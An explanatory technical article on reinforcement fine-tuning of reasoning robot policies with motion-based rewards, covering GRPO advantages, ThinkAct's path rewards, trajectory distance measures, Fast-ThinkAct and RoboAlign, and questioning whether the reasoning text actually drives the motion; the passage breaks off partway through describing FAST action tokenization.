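# Reinforcement fine-tuning of reasoning robot policies with rewards based on motion

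## Background: reasoning robot policies and reinforcement fine-tuning

A reasoning robot policy is an AI model that generates text about its task before it generates motion. Given a camera image and the instruction to put a carrot in a red bowl, it might write that the gripper already holds the carrot and that the bowl lies to the right, then output motor commands that move the arm right. Engineers first train such a model to imitate examples. Many then add reinforcement fine-tuning, in which the model produces several attempts at the same input, a scoring rule grades them, and training makes the better attempts more probable. Language-model developers had used this method to improve written reasoning in mathematics, where the score depends on the final answer. In robotics the score can depend on the motion, so engineers need a way to tell good motion from bad but don't have to specify what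 good reasoning looks like. Such a score doesn't show how much the text has to do with the motion, which is harder to establish.

### Vision-language-action models

In robotics, a policy maps a robot's inputs to its actions. A vision-language-action model (VLA) is a policy that works internally much like a large language model, but it takes in camera images and the robot's state as well as text, and it outputs actions instead of text. Figure, Unitree, Physical Intelligence and Nvidia are among the companies that use VLAs, according to the newsletter Construction Physics.

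The term dates from RT-2, which Google announced in July 2023. Its developers started from a vision-language model, which takes images and text and generates text, and trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations in which people steered robots by remote control. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the output as a string of eight numbers, seven of which set the position, angle and opening of the gripper. When the researchers told the robot to move a Coke can to Taylor Swift, it carried the can toward her photograph. She did not appear in the robot data, so the model's knowledge of her came from the web material used to train the original model. Developers build robot controllers from language models in large part because they hope for more of this transfer.

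Language models generate tokens, the word fragments of their vocabulary, one at a time. To make these models control robots, designers assign tokens to motor commands. OpenVLA, an open model that much later work builds on, divides each dimension of movement into 256 bins and represents a command as seven tokens, one per dimension. Generating tokens in sequence is slow. The smallest RT-2 model produced about five commands a second, while smooth control needs about fifty. Later models therefore generate an action chunk, a short sequence of commands, all at once. Physical Intelligence's models produce chunks of up to 50 commands by flow matching, a technique that starts from random numbers and refines them together into a usable sequence. The robot executes part or all of the chunk, takes a new image and repeats. For a car, the chunk is a planned trajectory. The driving policy in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1*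 (2025) generates 64 waypoints spaced a tenth of a second apart.

### Why designers add text

RT-2 and OpenVLA map images directly to commands. In *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024) added a passage of reasoning before the command. They borrowed the idea from language models, which solve hard problems more reliably when they write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, but they argued that a robot also needs other kinds of steps. Their policy first restates the task, lists a plan and picks the current subtask, much as a language model would. Then it names a low-level move such as "move right", gives the pixel position of the gripper, and lists the objects in view with a bounding box for each. These later steps make the chain of thought "embodied", because the model cannot get them right without using the image.

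On a real robot arm, the policy succeeded in 66% of trials from a familiar camera angle and 64% from an unfamiliar one. An OpenVLA policy with the same base model and demonstrations, but no reasoning, reached 44% and 30%. A version that wrote out only plans and subtasks reached 48% from both angles, so much of the gain came from the embodied steps.

People can also read and edit the text. When the policy failed to pick up a screwdriver, its reasoning showed that it had labelled a hammer as the screwdriver. On tasks where the policy alone succeeded 32% of the time, working a single correction from an operator into the reasoning raised success considerably. Zawalski and colleagues warned that the final action could still deviate from the plan in the text, and reported only that text and action often correlate strongly. Generating the text also takes time, since the model produced 350 tokens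 per control step, compared with 7 for OpenVLA.

Reasoning text can help a robot policy, but it is less clear why. *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) sets out three hypotheses. Learning to produce the text may give the model better internal representations of the scene. It may serve as a curriculum, in which the model learns the easy link from "move right" to a motor command before the hard link from raw image to command. Or the extra tokens may give the model more computation before it acts. If better representations or a curriculum explain the gain, designers can train with text and leave it out at run time.

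In *TacitVLA*, Lu, You and colleagues (2026) trained pairs of policies on identical data. In each pair, one policy's action module could read the current reasoning and the other's could not. The blocked version did as well on all four benchmarks, although on two it could still read its notes from earlier steps. A gain from reasoning text is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that the robot uses the text when it moves.

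### Text, action and the direct path

Some notation makes this precise. Let *o* stand for everything the policy observes, namely images, instruction and robot state. Let *z* be the reasoning text and *a* the action, usually a chunk. The policy π first samples *z* given *o*, then samples *a* given both:

$$\pi(z, a \mid o) = \pi(z \mid o)\,\pi(a \mid o, z)$$

Yin, Lin and colleagues (2025) write their policy the same way in *DeepThinkVLA*, using different symbols. They argue that an instruction such as "tidy the table" fits many possible motions, but far fewer remain once the text specifies a step, which makes the second factor easier to learn.

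The argument is plausible, but the second factor, π(*a* | *o*, *z*), depends on *o* as well as *z*. An action module that receives an image with the bowl on the right can move right regardless of the text. This route from observation to action, bypassing the text, is the direct path. If π(*a* | *o*, *z*) is the same for every *z*, the text has no effect on the action. If the action depended on *z* alone, the robot would have to act only from its own description of the scene, and it would struggle because text such as "move right" is far too coarse to place a gripper on a carrot. Practical policies therefore need some direct path, but how much the text influences the action remains an open question. *Say the Same, Act Differently* (2026) found that in two reasoning VLAs, Alpamayo and InstructVLA, the text carries some information about the action but does not determine it.

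The model generates the text *z* from *o*, so *z* can't contain anything about the scene that *o* didn't already contain. According to Lu and colleagues, reading the text gives the action module more computation but no new information. An operator's correction does add information, because the operator knows something that the policy missed.

A policy is behaviourally consistent when its text and motion agree, as when an observer reads "move right" and sees the arm go right. Causal dependence is a stronger property, which requires the policy to compute the motion through the text, so that changing the words to "move left" would send the arm left. A policy that uses only the direct path from image to action can still be perfectly consistent, because its text and action both derive from the same image.

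### Three ways of connecting text to motor output

In the original arrangement, used by Zawalski and colleagues, one model generates the reasoning text token by token and then the action tokens. Each action token can depend on both the text and the image. Many newer systems keep this order but leave the motion to an action expert, a smaller network joined to the main one (the backbone). The expert generates the whole action chunk by flow matching. In *Alpamayo-R1*, it takes as input the backbone's stored internal states for the images, the car's recent motion and the reasoning, so the images can still influence the motion directly as well as through the reasoning.

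A different design separates the reasoner from the controller. In *ThinkAct* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025), a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters generates text and then a plan, which it passes as an internal vector to an action model with 432 million parameters. The action model never receives the text, so the text can influence the motion only through what the vector retains of it. The action model also receives the image and the instruction, and it can operate on these alone. It uses each vector for several control steps, so slow reasoning can run alongside fast control.

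*RoboAlign* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2026) connects reasoning to action most loosely. It first trains a vision-language model to reason and then generate action tokens. It then freezes the model, attaches a new action head (an output network that turns the model's internal states into motor commands) and trains only the head on demonstrations from the target robot. The finished policy no longer uses the action tokens, but it keeps the frozen model and its way of representing a scene. Reasoning can improve the robot by shaping those representations, even if the finished policy generates no text.

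### Supervised training on annotated reasoning

The obvious way to make a policy reason is to show it examples of reasoning. Each training example then consists of an observation *o*, an annotated text *z\** and a demonstrated action *a\**, and training minimises

$$L = -\log \pi(z^* \mid o) - \log \pi(a^* \mid o, z^*)$$

The first term makes the annotated words probable given the observation. The second makes the demonstrated action probable given the observation and those words.

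Robot datasets record actions but rarely any reasoning, so it has to be added. Zawalski and colleagues automated this for more than 2.5 million time steps, which took seven days. One model described each scene and another drew bounding boxes. A script converted the arm's movement over the next four time steps into one of 729 stock phrases such as "move left". Google's Gemini model then wrote a plan and subtasks to match the movements. Because the annotator had access to what the robot was about to do and wrote a rationale for it, text and motion agree in such data by construction.

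*Alpamayo-R1* illustrates how much work more careful labels take. Human annotators first marked the relevant objects from the two seconds before a driving decision, so that later events could not influence the explanation. They then picked the decision from a fixed list and wrote the reasoning. A second annotator checked every label, and auditors rechecked 10 to 20% of them. NVIDIA planned for human-verified labels to make up only about a tenth of the 700,000 video segments, and large models labelled the rest.

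Supervised training has been criticised as expensive and prone to overfitting. Huang and colleagues say that models trained this way overfit to particular scenes and patterns of reasoning, and Yin and colleagues describe the same tendency as shallow memorisation. *Alpamayo-R1* adds that the model may cite causes that are absent from the image, or write text that contradicts its own trajectory. The loss helps explain the contradiction, because both of its terms use the annotated text *z\** and neither compares the text the policy generates at run time with the action that follows. The model can also lower the second term by using only *o* and ignoring *z\**.

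Supervised training on reasoning can even make a policy worse. Kim and colleagues took a model that already generated action tokens, trained it further on paired reasoning and actions from one robot dataset, and built a policy from it for LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation tasks. Success fell from 78.7% to 67.7%. They attribute the drop to poor transfer between the two datasets and the loss of earlier abilities, so the result is stronger evidence against this training method than against reasoning itself.

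### Reinforcement fine-tuning step by step

The usual algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematical reasoning. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization, needs a second network of about the same size as the policy to estimate the expected score. GRPO replaces that estimate with the average score of several responses to the same input.

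The process begins with a round of supervised training, called a cold start, which teaches the model the output format and some basic skill. An ordinary vision-language model cannot generate meaningful action tokens, and if every attempt is worthless, reinforcement learning has no better attempts to reinforce. *VLA-Thinker* (2026), for example, cold-starts its policy on synthetic reasoning and then applies GRPO. This recipe still needs some annotated reasoning, but does not rely on it entirely.

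Next, the current policy generates a group of *G* responses to one observation. Each response *y*ᵢ consists of a text *z*ᵢ followed by an action *a*ᵢ. The responses differ because sampling is random. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64, while Huang and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both used groups of five. When the score depends on completing a task, one response covers a whole episode, with many rounds of text and action.

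A scoring rule then gives each response a reward *r*ᵢ, often with a small extra amount for correct formatting. The rewards matter only relative to one another. GRPO converts them into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Take four responses, two of which succeed. The mean is 0.5, each reward lies 0.5 away from it, and the standard deviation is also 0.5, so the advantages are +1, +1, −1 and −1. Other groups behave less evenly:

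| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| 0.81, 0.81, 0.80, 0.80 | 0.805 | 0.005 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | none (all differences are zero) |

If only one of the four responses succeeds, it gets a large positive advantage. Four equal rewards give no learning signal, whether all four responses succeeded or all four failed. *DAPO* (2025), a refinement of GRPO, discards such groups and keeps sampling until it has a full batch of mixed ones. Several robot rewards are graded scores, like those in the row with rewards of 0.81 and 0.80. Dividing by the standard deviation gives the 0.01 difference in that row the same weight as the difference between success and failure. *Alpamayo-R1* subtracts the mean but doesn't divide by the standard deviation, which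 would leave advantages of only ±0.005 in that row.

The update then raises the probability of responses with positive advantage and lowers the others. It does so by maximising

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\Big(\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

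$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t} \mid o,\, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_{i,t} \mid o,\, y_{i,<t})}$$

θ stands for the model's parameters, |*y*ᵢ| is the number of tokens in response *i*, and *y*ᵢ,ₜ is its token at position *t*. The ratio ρ compares the token's probability under the updated policy with its probability under π_old, the policy that generated the group. The two policies are identical at the start, so ρ is 1.

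Clipping limits how far a single group can move the policy. With ε = 0.2, a typical value, the objective stops pushing up the probability of a token with positive advantage once it has risen by a fifth, and stops pushing down the probability of a token with negative advantage once it has fallen by a fifth. *DAPO* notes that this leaves little room for rare tokens to become more likely, since a token with probability 0.01 gets no upward push beyond 0.012. Clipping matters only when training makes several updates from the same group. *DeepSeekMath* made just one, so ρ was still 1 and clipping had no effect.

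The last term penalises drift from a reference model π_ref, usually the model as it was after the cold start. The Kullback–Leibler divergence D_KL measures how far the new policy's token probabilities have moved from those of π_ref, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty helps the policy keep its language ability and earlier skills while it is trained to increase reward. *DAPO* drops the term on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from its starting point anyway.

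The advantage *A*ᵢ in the formula carries no index *t*. Every token of a response usually receives the same one, whether it belongs to the reasoning or to the action. At the first update the push on response *i* is, leaving aside the averaging over tokens and the drift penalty,

$$A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i, a_i \mid o) = A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(z_i \mid o) + A_i\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid o, z_i)$$

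If the robot does well, training makes the words that preceded the motion more probable along with the motion, including any false or irrelevant sentences. In the policy of Zawalski and colleagues, 7 of the 350 tokens per step are for the action, so 98% of the terms in the inner sum would concern text. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that scores each reasoning step separately, but it requires a way to judge reasoning steps, which a score for motion does not provide.

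### The four rewards

An action-grounded reward *r*ᵢ is any training score computed from planned, predicted or executed motion. Robot developers have built four main kinds. A path reward, used by Huang and colleagues, scores how closely a path that the policy plans in the camera image matches a demonstrated one. An action-accuracy reward, used by Kim and colleagues, scores how closely the generated motor commands or waypoints match the demonstrated ones. A success reward, used by Yin and colleagues, is given at the end of an episode and depends on whether the robot completed the task. A consistency reward, one of several scores in *Alpamayo-R1*, measures agreement between the motion stated in the text and the motion that the policy generates. Each of these rewards changes the text as well as the motion, since GRPO applies the same advantage to both. A further question is whether any of them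 makes the text control the motion.

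## Scoring a planned path against a demonstration

A path reward compares a planned path with a demonstrated one before any robot moves. The main example is ThinkAct, which Huang and colleagues released in July 2025. They considered rewarding task completion in a simulator, but objected that this would restrict training to particular simulators. A path reward needs only video, and the video doesn't have to include a robot, since a person's hand moving a cup across a table also traces a path.

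### From reasoning to motor commands

ThinkAct's reasoning model started as Qwen2.5-VL, an open vision-language model. The cold start used 30,000 gripper paths, 100,000 questions about robot and household tasks, and 165,000 general questions about videos. Only the general video questions came with written reasoning, and the prompts for everything else included an instruction to answer directly. So when reinforcement learning began, the model could list a path and reason about a video, but it had not been trained on any examples of reasoning about a path.

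During reinforcement learning, the prompt gives an instruction and asks for eight points that take the gripper from its current position to where the task ends. Coordinates run from 0 to 1 across the image. The prompt also asks the model to reason first and suggests considering subtasks, obstacles and adjustments to the plan. When told to put an eggplant in a yellow basket, the trained model wrote that the eggplant was in the sink and the basket at the top left, and that the gripper would move to the eggplant, lift it and carry it to the basket.

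Software also produces the demonstrated path, so nobody has to draw it. A detector locates the gripper in each frame of a robot video, or the hand in a video of a person, and another algorithm simplifies the track to eight points. Any detector errors become part of the target path.

GRPO then trains the reasoning model for 6,000 updates. The data for this stage contain 12,500 paths and about 30,500 questions, so fewer than a third of the examples carry a path reward. The reward for a question depends on whether the model chooses the right option or on how much its wording overlaps with a reference answer.

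Huang and colleagues then freeze the reasoning model and train the action model to imitate the motor commands in robot demonstrations. The plan vector that guides the action model consists of the internal states from which the reasoning model writes the eight points, rather than the points themselves as numbers. The action model uses each plan vector for 15 control steps on SimplerEnv, a set of simulated tasks for two kinds of robot arm, and for 75 on LIBERO.

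### The goal and trajectory rewards

Let *p*₁ to *p*₈ be the planned points and *p̂*₁ to *p̂*₈ the demonstrated ones. The goal reward looks only at where the path starts and ends:

$$r_{\text{goal}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f(p_1,\hat p_1) + f(p_8,\hat p_8)\big), \qquad f(p,\hat p) = \max\big(0,\ 1-\|p-\hat p\|^2\big)$$

The trajectory reward compares the whole planned path τ with the demonstrated path τ̂:

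$$r_{\text{traj}} = \max\big(0,\ 1 - d(\tau,\hat\tau)\big)$$

Here *d* is the dynamic time warping distance. It solves a problem with comparing points in order, first with first and second with second. Two paths can follow the same line but space their points differently, and then a point-by-point comparison reports a large error where there is hardly any. Dynamic time warping lets a point on one path match several neighbouring points on the other, provided that the matches never go backwards and leave no point out. Among all such matchings, it takes the one with the smallest total distance. A computer finds this total by filling in a grid, in which *D*(*i*, *j*) is the best total for the first *i* points of one path and the first *j* points of the other:

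$$D(i,j) = \|p_i-\hat p_j\| + \min\big(D(i-1,j),\ D(i,j-1),\ D(i-1,j-1)\big)$$

Suppose a demonstration along a straight line passes through 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, while the plan passes through 0, 0.2, 0.6 and 0.6. Compared in order, the points differ by 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 0, a total of 0.5. Dynamic time warping matches the plan's 0.2 with both 0.1 and 0.2 in the demonstration, and matches both of the plan's points at 0.6 with the demonstration's last point. This reduces the total to 0.1, so the trajectory reward would be 0.9 instead of 0.5.

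The full reward gives the goal and trajectory rewards equal weight and adds a small score for format:

$$r = 0.9\,(0.5\,r_{\text{goal}} + 0.5\,r_{\text{traj}}) + 0.1\,r_{\text{format}}$$

Even with equal weights, small errors lower the trajectory reward far more than the goal reward. Suppose a plan runs parallel to a straight demonstrated path, 0.05 of the image side away from it. The goal reward squares this error, so it falls by 0.0025. The trajectory reward falls by 0.4 if *d* is the total over eight matches, or by 0.05 if it is an average. Huang and colleagues don't specify which they use.

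### A worked example

Suppose that five responses plan a path with the right starting point and that their end points miss by 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 of the image side. Looking at the goal reward alone, GRPO would score them like this:

| End point off by | Goal reward | Difference from the mean | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | +0.030 | +1.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | +0.025 | +0.85 |
| 0.2 | 0.98 | +0.010 | +0.34 |
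| 0.3 | 0.955 | −0.015 | −0.51 |
| 0.4 | 0.92 | −0.050 | −1.70 |

The mean is 0.97 and the standard deviation about 0.0295. An error of 0.4 is about 90 pixels in the action model's 224-pixel-wide images, yet a plan that ends that far from the target still earns a goal reward of 0.92 out of 1. The rewards for a good plan and a useless one are therefore close together, but dividing by the standard deviation spreads them out. The weight of 0.45 on the goal reward doesn't affect the result, because it shrinks the gaps and the standard deviation equally. In a real group, the trajectory reward would also vary.

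Because the advantages are relative, training reinforces the plan that misses by 0.1, or about 22 pixels, almost as strongly as the perfect one. An error of that size could easily make a gripper miss a can. If later groups contain only plans that miss by less than 0.1, dividing by the smaller standard deviation of their rewards spreads their advantages apart again, so training can keep refining the end point.

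The same arithmetic applies when every plan is bad. *FIRE-VLA* (2026), which trains a driving model on planned waypoints, points out that GRPO can still rank candidates that all fail in a similar way, but the best of them need not show a way out of the failure. A group of five plans that all head for the wrong object would produce advantages much like those in the table.

Formatting matters more than its weight of 0.1 suggests. Missing the end point by 0.4 lowers a response's total reward by 0.45 × 0.08, or 0.036, through the goal reward, while a formatting mistake lowers it by 0.1. Early in training, when many responses are badly formatted, much of the training signal could go toward correcting the format.

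### What the plan adds and what reinforcement learning adds

ThinkAct scored 11 to 17 percentage points higher than its own action model running without plans across the three SimplerEnv settings. Some of this gain comes from having a plan, and some from reinforcement learning. The gain can be divided up because Huang and colleagues also tested versions of the system with parts of the reward removed. The SimplerEnv score for the action model alone is the mean over the three settings.

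| Policy (July 2025) | SimplerEnv success (%) | LIBERO success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Action model without plans | 45.5 | 76.8 |
| With plans from the cold-started model | 56.4 | 79.1 |
| After reinforcement learning on questions, no path reward | 56.9 | 81.6 |
| With the trajectory reward but no goal reward | 59.1 | 81.7 |
| With the goal reward but no trajectory reward | 59.2 | 82.1 |
| With both | 60.1 | 84.4 |

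On SimplerEnv, most of the improvement comes from the plan. Plans from the cold-started model add 10.9 points, reinforcement learning on questions adds 0.5, and the path rewards add 3.2, a little over a fifth of the total gain of 14.6. The 7.6-point gain on LIBERO is split almost evenly, with 2.3 from the plan, 2.5 from the questions and 2.8 from the path rewards.

The 10.9-point difference may overstate the plan's effect. To connect the plan vector to the action model, Huang and colleagues trained that model further on 100,000 robot samples, and they don't say whether the version without plans received the same training. If it didn't, some of the difference could come from the extra training. They also didn't test a model that plans a path without writing any reasoning, so the difference can't be attributed to the written reasoning.

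The effects of the goal and trajectory rewards are also hard to separate. On SimplerEnv either one alone recovers about two-thirds of their combined gain, but on LIBERO almost all of the gain requires both. I expect considerable overlap, since the trajectory reward also covers the start and end points. The ablation has no error ranges, and several of these differences are smaller than a point. The evidence is stronger for the combined effect, around three points on both benchmarks, than for any ranking of the two.

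The gains were uneven across tasks. Success at picking up a Coke can rose from 64.3% to 92.0% in the SimplerEnv setting that most closely copies the real scene. Success at stacking blocks rose only from 0 to 8.7%, and ThinkAct still trailed Magma, a competing model without written reasoning, at opening and closing drawers. The gains may have been uneven because eight points in a flat image specify where to go but not depth, grip or force.

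The absolute scores are now out of date. LIBERO has nearly saturated since ThinkAct scored 84.4%, and *In-Context VLA* (August 2026) reports an average of 97.4%. The comparison between training variants is still useful, but a new method can no longer gain eight points on LIBERO, whatever reward it uses.

### What the reward reads

The path scores depend only on the eight points, and the format score checks only the response's structure. Two responses to the instruction to put a carrot in a bowl could therefore list the same eight points leading right, even though one contains the correct statement that the bowl is on the right and the other the false statement that it is on the left. If both follow the required format, they earn the same reward and the same advantage, so training makes both texts more probable or both less probable.

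Over many samples, true reasoning can still gain an advantage if it tends to lead to better points, but only where the points depend on the text as well as the image.

Path rewards also don't score what the robot does. The action model learns after reinforcement learning has finished, so if the robot doesn't follow the plan and knocks over the bowl, the plan's score does not change. Rewards computed from motor commands reduce this problem because they score output much closer to the robot's motion.

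Huang and colleagues present self-correction as a capability that reasoning brings out. In their main example, the robot has to put a box of cream cheese and some butter into a basket, and it drops the box on the way. The model's reasoning text includes a description of the drop and a proposal to reconsider the task. The model then plans a path back to the box, and the robot picks it up and finishes the task. Two other examples follow the same pattern, with a mug the gripper can't hold securely and a box it fails to pick up.

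The path reward explains little of this impressive sequence. It never scored a recovery by a robot, and several other parts of the system could have produced the behaviour. The path-planning prompt encourages the model to reflect and adjust its plan, and the question-answering prompt even suggests expressions such as "wait" and "Hmm". Reinforcement learning also included about 500 questions about robot failures. For the demonstration, the researchers gave the model a short video instead of a single image, to show the drop as it happened.

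The return to the box could also have come from the action model, which receives a current image showing where the box has landed. One could test this by making the robot drop objects and comparing its recoveries with an updated plan and with the old one. The closest available evidence comes from varying how often ThinkAct replans on LIBERO. Replanning every 25, 50, 75 or 100 steps gave success rates of 84.0, 84.6, 84.4 and 83.7%. Huang and colleagues suggest that the slight drop at 100 steps comes from noticing failures too late. But if written self-correction rescued many episodes, one would expect less frequent replanning to lower the success rate more than this. Perhaps few LIBERO episodes contain the kind of failure shown in the examples.

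### Other ways to score a plan

Other systems from 2025 used the same general approach with different scores. *Robot-R1* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) turned the plan into a multiple-choice question. The model sees an image and the gripper's current 3D position, reasons, and picks the next important position from four options. It earns a reward for a correct choice and a separate score for format. In two other types of question, the model identifies the gripper's current position or the movement it needs next, such as "move up". The researchers chose multiple choice because continuous space contains so many possible positions that a model would rarely find a good one by chance.

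Multiple choice makes the search easier but gives up detail. The wrong options are random positions, many of them probably far from the right one, so the model may need only a rough idea of the scene to choose correctly. Wrong answers earn no partial credit. The questions about movement come close to scoring language about motion, because the correct answer is a phrase such as "move up", but the reward depends only on the selected answer and not on the reasoning before it. After training on 7,500 questions from five simulated tasks, the model's task performance on a separate manipulation benchmark improved by 31%.

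*Embodied-R1* (Yuan, Cui and colleagues, 2025) gives a more basic reason for using rewards. An instruction to point to an empty space on a table has many correct answers, but supervised training supplies one and treats the others as errors. The paper's reward for such tasks accepts any point inside the correct region. A smaller component of the reward increases as the point gets closer to the region's centre, so a near miss still provides some guidance.

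This argument works less well for whole paths, which Yuan and colleagues score by comparing the plan with a single demonstrated path of the object. They interpolate both to the same number of points and calculate the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared distance. The reward is 1 for errors below a lower threshold and falls linearly to 0 at an upper one. If the demonstrator moved a cup around the left of a vase, a safe plan around the right would score badly. ThinkAct's trajectory reward has the same weakness.

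The two systems differ more in what happens after planning. In *Embodied-R1*, the robot follows the planned points. One version passes grasping and placing points to a motion planner, which finds a route without collisions. Another uses depth measurements to convert the planned image path into a path in space. An error in the points therefore becomes an error in the motion, whereas ThinkAct's action model can compensate using the image. This ties the reward more directly to the robot's motion, although the model can still choose its points without relying on its written reasoning.

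Yuan and colleagues tested how much reasoning contributes by training four versions of the model to point at places described in words. On the benchmark Where2Place, reinforcement learning reached 65.5% accuracy with reasoning and 63.0% without it, while supervised training reached 41.3% with reasoning and 36.9% without. On a second, more demanding benchmark, reinforcement learning scored 65.4% with reasoning and 60.5% without, while supervised training scored 47.7% with reasoning and 50.5% without. Rewards made a far larger difference than reasoning, which added 2.5 to 5 points when the model was trained with rewards. These tests involve only single points, so they may understate the value of reasoning for a longer path.

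On SimplerEnv's tasks for the WidowX arm, *Embodied-R1* succeeded in 56.2% of trials, compared with 43.8% for ThinkAct. I wouldn't conclude that one reward is better than the other, because the systems use different data and very different ways of executing a plan, and each task had only 24 trials.

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VLA-R1*, replaced dynamic time warping with a version of the Fréchet distance. People often explain this distance with a walker and a dog, each following one of the two paths without turning back. The distance is the shortest leash that allows both to reach the end. For paths made of separate points, *RynnBrain* (2026), which uses a Fréchet reward as well, gives the rule as

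$$c(i,j) = \max\big(\|p_i-\hat p_j\|,\ \min(c(i-1,j),\ c(i,j-1),\ c(i-1,j-1))\big)$$

This is the rule for dynamic time warping with the addition replaced by a maximum, so the Fréchet distance is the largest gap rather than the sum of all the gaps. For example, one eight-point plan might follow a straight demonstration exactly except for one point 0.3 to the side, while another eight-point plan runs 0.0375 to the side throughout. Dynamic time warping gives both a distance of 0.3, but the Fréchet distance is 0.3 for the first and 0.0375 for the second. Since one bad point can send a gripper into an obstacle, the Fréchet distance seems the better choice when the robot follows the path directly. But it is also more sensitive to a single mistake by the software that extracts the demonstrated path.

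Ye and colleagues add penalties to each matched pair of points when the paths head in different directions or their segments differ in length. A separate reward measures how well a predicted box covers the part of an object that the robot should use. In their ablation, the average path error was 128.4 with neither written reasoning nor reinforcement learning, on image coordinates running from 0 to 1,000. Training on 13,000 examples of written reasoning reduced the error to 124.6, and reinforcement learning then reduced it to 91.7. The ablation does not include reinforcement learning without reasoning, so the reasoning training may have made the rewards more effective. On a real robot, the full system completed 75% of 40 path-following trials.

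### Removing the text at run time

ThinkAct takes about 7.5 seconds to write out its reasoning and produce a plan. *Fast-ThinkAct* (Huang, Man and colleagues, 2026) keeps the rewards but removes the written reasoning from the finished policy.

The method trains a teacher and a student, each with 3 billion parameters, alongside each other. The teacher writes out its reasoning and receives ThinkAct's path rewards. The student produces six internal vectors instead of a long written passage, then generates five path points at once rather than writing them as text. Training selects the responses with the highest and lowest advantage from each group the teacher writes. In the worked example above, these would be the response with the perfect end point and the response that missed by 0.4. A small language model reads the student's six vectors, and the student learns to produce vectors that make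 this model more likely to generate the better response than the worse one. Two further training terms make the student's internal plan resemble the teacher's and its path points match the demonstration.

The path score now also determines which text the student should treat as good reasoning, but it still doesn't measure the content of that text. If the response with the best points contained a false description of the scene, the student would learn from that description too.

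In January 2026, *Fast-ThinkAct* reported a success rate of 89.7% on LIBERO and 0.8 seconds per plan, compared with 84.4% and 7.5 seconds for the 7-billion-parameter ThinkAct. The new system also uses a different action model on LIBERO and far more path data, so the shorter reasoning does not account for all of the improvement. Its teacher, which has the same action model and data but writes out its reasoning, reached 88.5%. Leaving out the text therefore did not lower the student's success rate and may have raised it slightly.

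The ablation for *Fast-ThinkAct* also includes a planner trained without any written reasoning, the comparison missing from the original ThinkAct experiments. The results below are from RoboTwin2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots. Scores for the action model alone and for the complete system are averages of the easy and hard settings.

| Policy (January 2026) | RoboTwin2.0 success (%) | LIBERO success (%) |
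|---|---|---|
| Action model without plans | 39.6 | not reported |
| Planner trained without written reasoning | 42.8 | 86.9 |
| After training on written reasoning | 43.3 | 87.2 |
| After reinforcement learning (the teacher) | 45.8 | 88.5 |
| Student with six internal vectors | 46.1 | 89.7 |

Learning to plan a path adds 3.2 points on RoboTwin2.0 without any written reasoning. Supervised examples of reasoning add another 0.5, and reinforcement learning adds 2.5. As with ThinkAct, the action model may have benefited from extra training when it was connected to the planner, so the plan itself may account for less than the full 3.2 points. But on both benchmarks, supervised reasoning adds little and reinforcement learning adds more.

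The small language model can still turn the student's vectors into sentences for a person to read. *Fast-ThinkAct* warns that these sentences can be plausible but inaccurate. It says these errors do not affect the robot's actions, because the action model uses the internal plan, not the decoded text.

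## Scoring the motor commands that follow the reasoning

Motor commands include depth, rotation and grip, which a path in a flat image leaves out. RoboAlign, which Kim and colleagues released in March 2026, is the main example of an action-accuracy reward for robot arms. It scores the action tokens that the model generates after its reasoning.

### The gap between answering questions and moving

Robot developers often train a vision-language model on questions about robot scenes, such as which object is closer or where a gripper should grip, before they build a policy on it. This training improves the model's answers but often doesn't improve the robot's control. Kim and colleagues built policies on several models that specialise in such questions. RoboBrain 2.0 had the highest reasoning scores of the models they compared, but the policy built on it had the lowest success rate on LIBERO.

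Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLM4VLA*, ran a more systematic test. They used versions of Qwen2.5-VL with extra training on tasks such as pointing at locations, estimating distances and judging robot trajectories. They added the same small action network to each and trained the resulting policies on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark in which a robot arm attempts chains of five tasks. Every version did worse than the original model, mostly by a small margin, including one that had improved by 60% on questions about robot trajectories.

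Kim and colleagues blame a gap between language and motor commands, since a model can learn to pick the right words without learning how to move. Zhang and colleagues point to the vision encoder, the part of the model that turns an image into features. They trained Qwen3-VL to generate motor tokens from real robot images. With the vision encoder frozen, this training did not help. When they let the encoder change, success on four SimplerEnv tasks rose from 27.6% to 45.7% for a policy whose encoder stayed frozen afterwards, and from 56.3% to 59.4% for one that kept training it. On either account, a backbone for control needs some training on motor commands, and RoboAlign provides part of it through a reward.

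### How FAST turns motion into tokens

OpenVLA uses one token for each dimension of a command. With this scheme, a two-armed robot that receives 50 commands a second needs 700 tokens for each second of motion, and most of them are nearly identical to earlier ones. A model can reach a low training loss by copying earlier tokens, without learning the task. RoboAlign instead uses the compressed tokens that Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues introduced in *FAST* (2025).

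The method first rescales each dimension of movement so that nearly all commands lie between −1 and 1. It then applies the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG image compression also uses. For the *H* commands *x*₀ to *x*₍H₋₁₎ in one dimension, the transform computes

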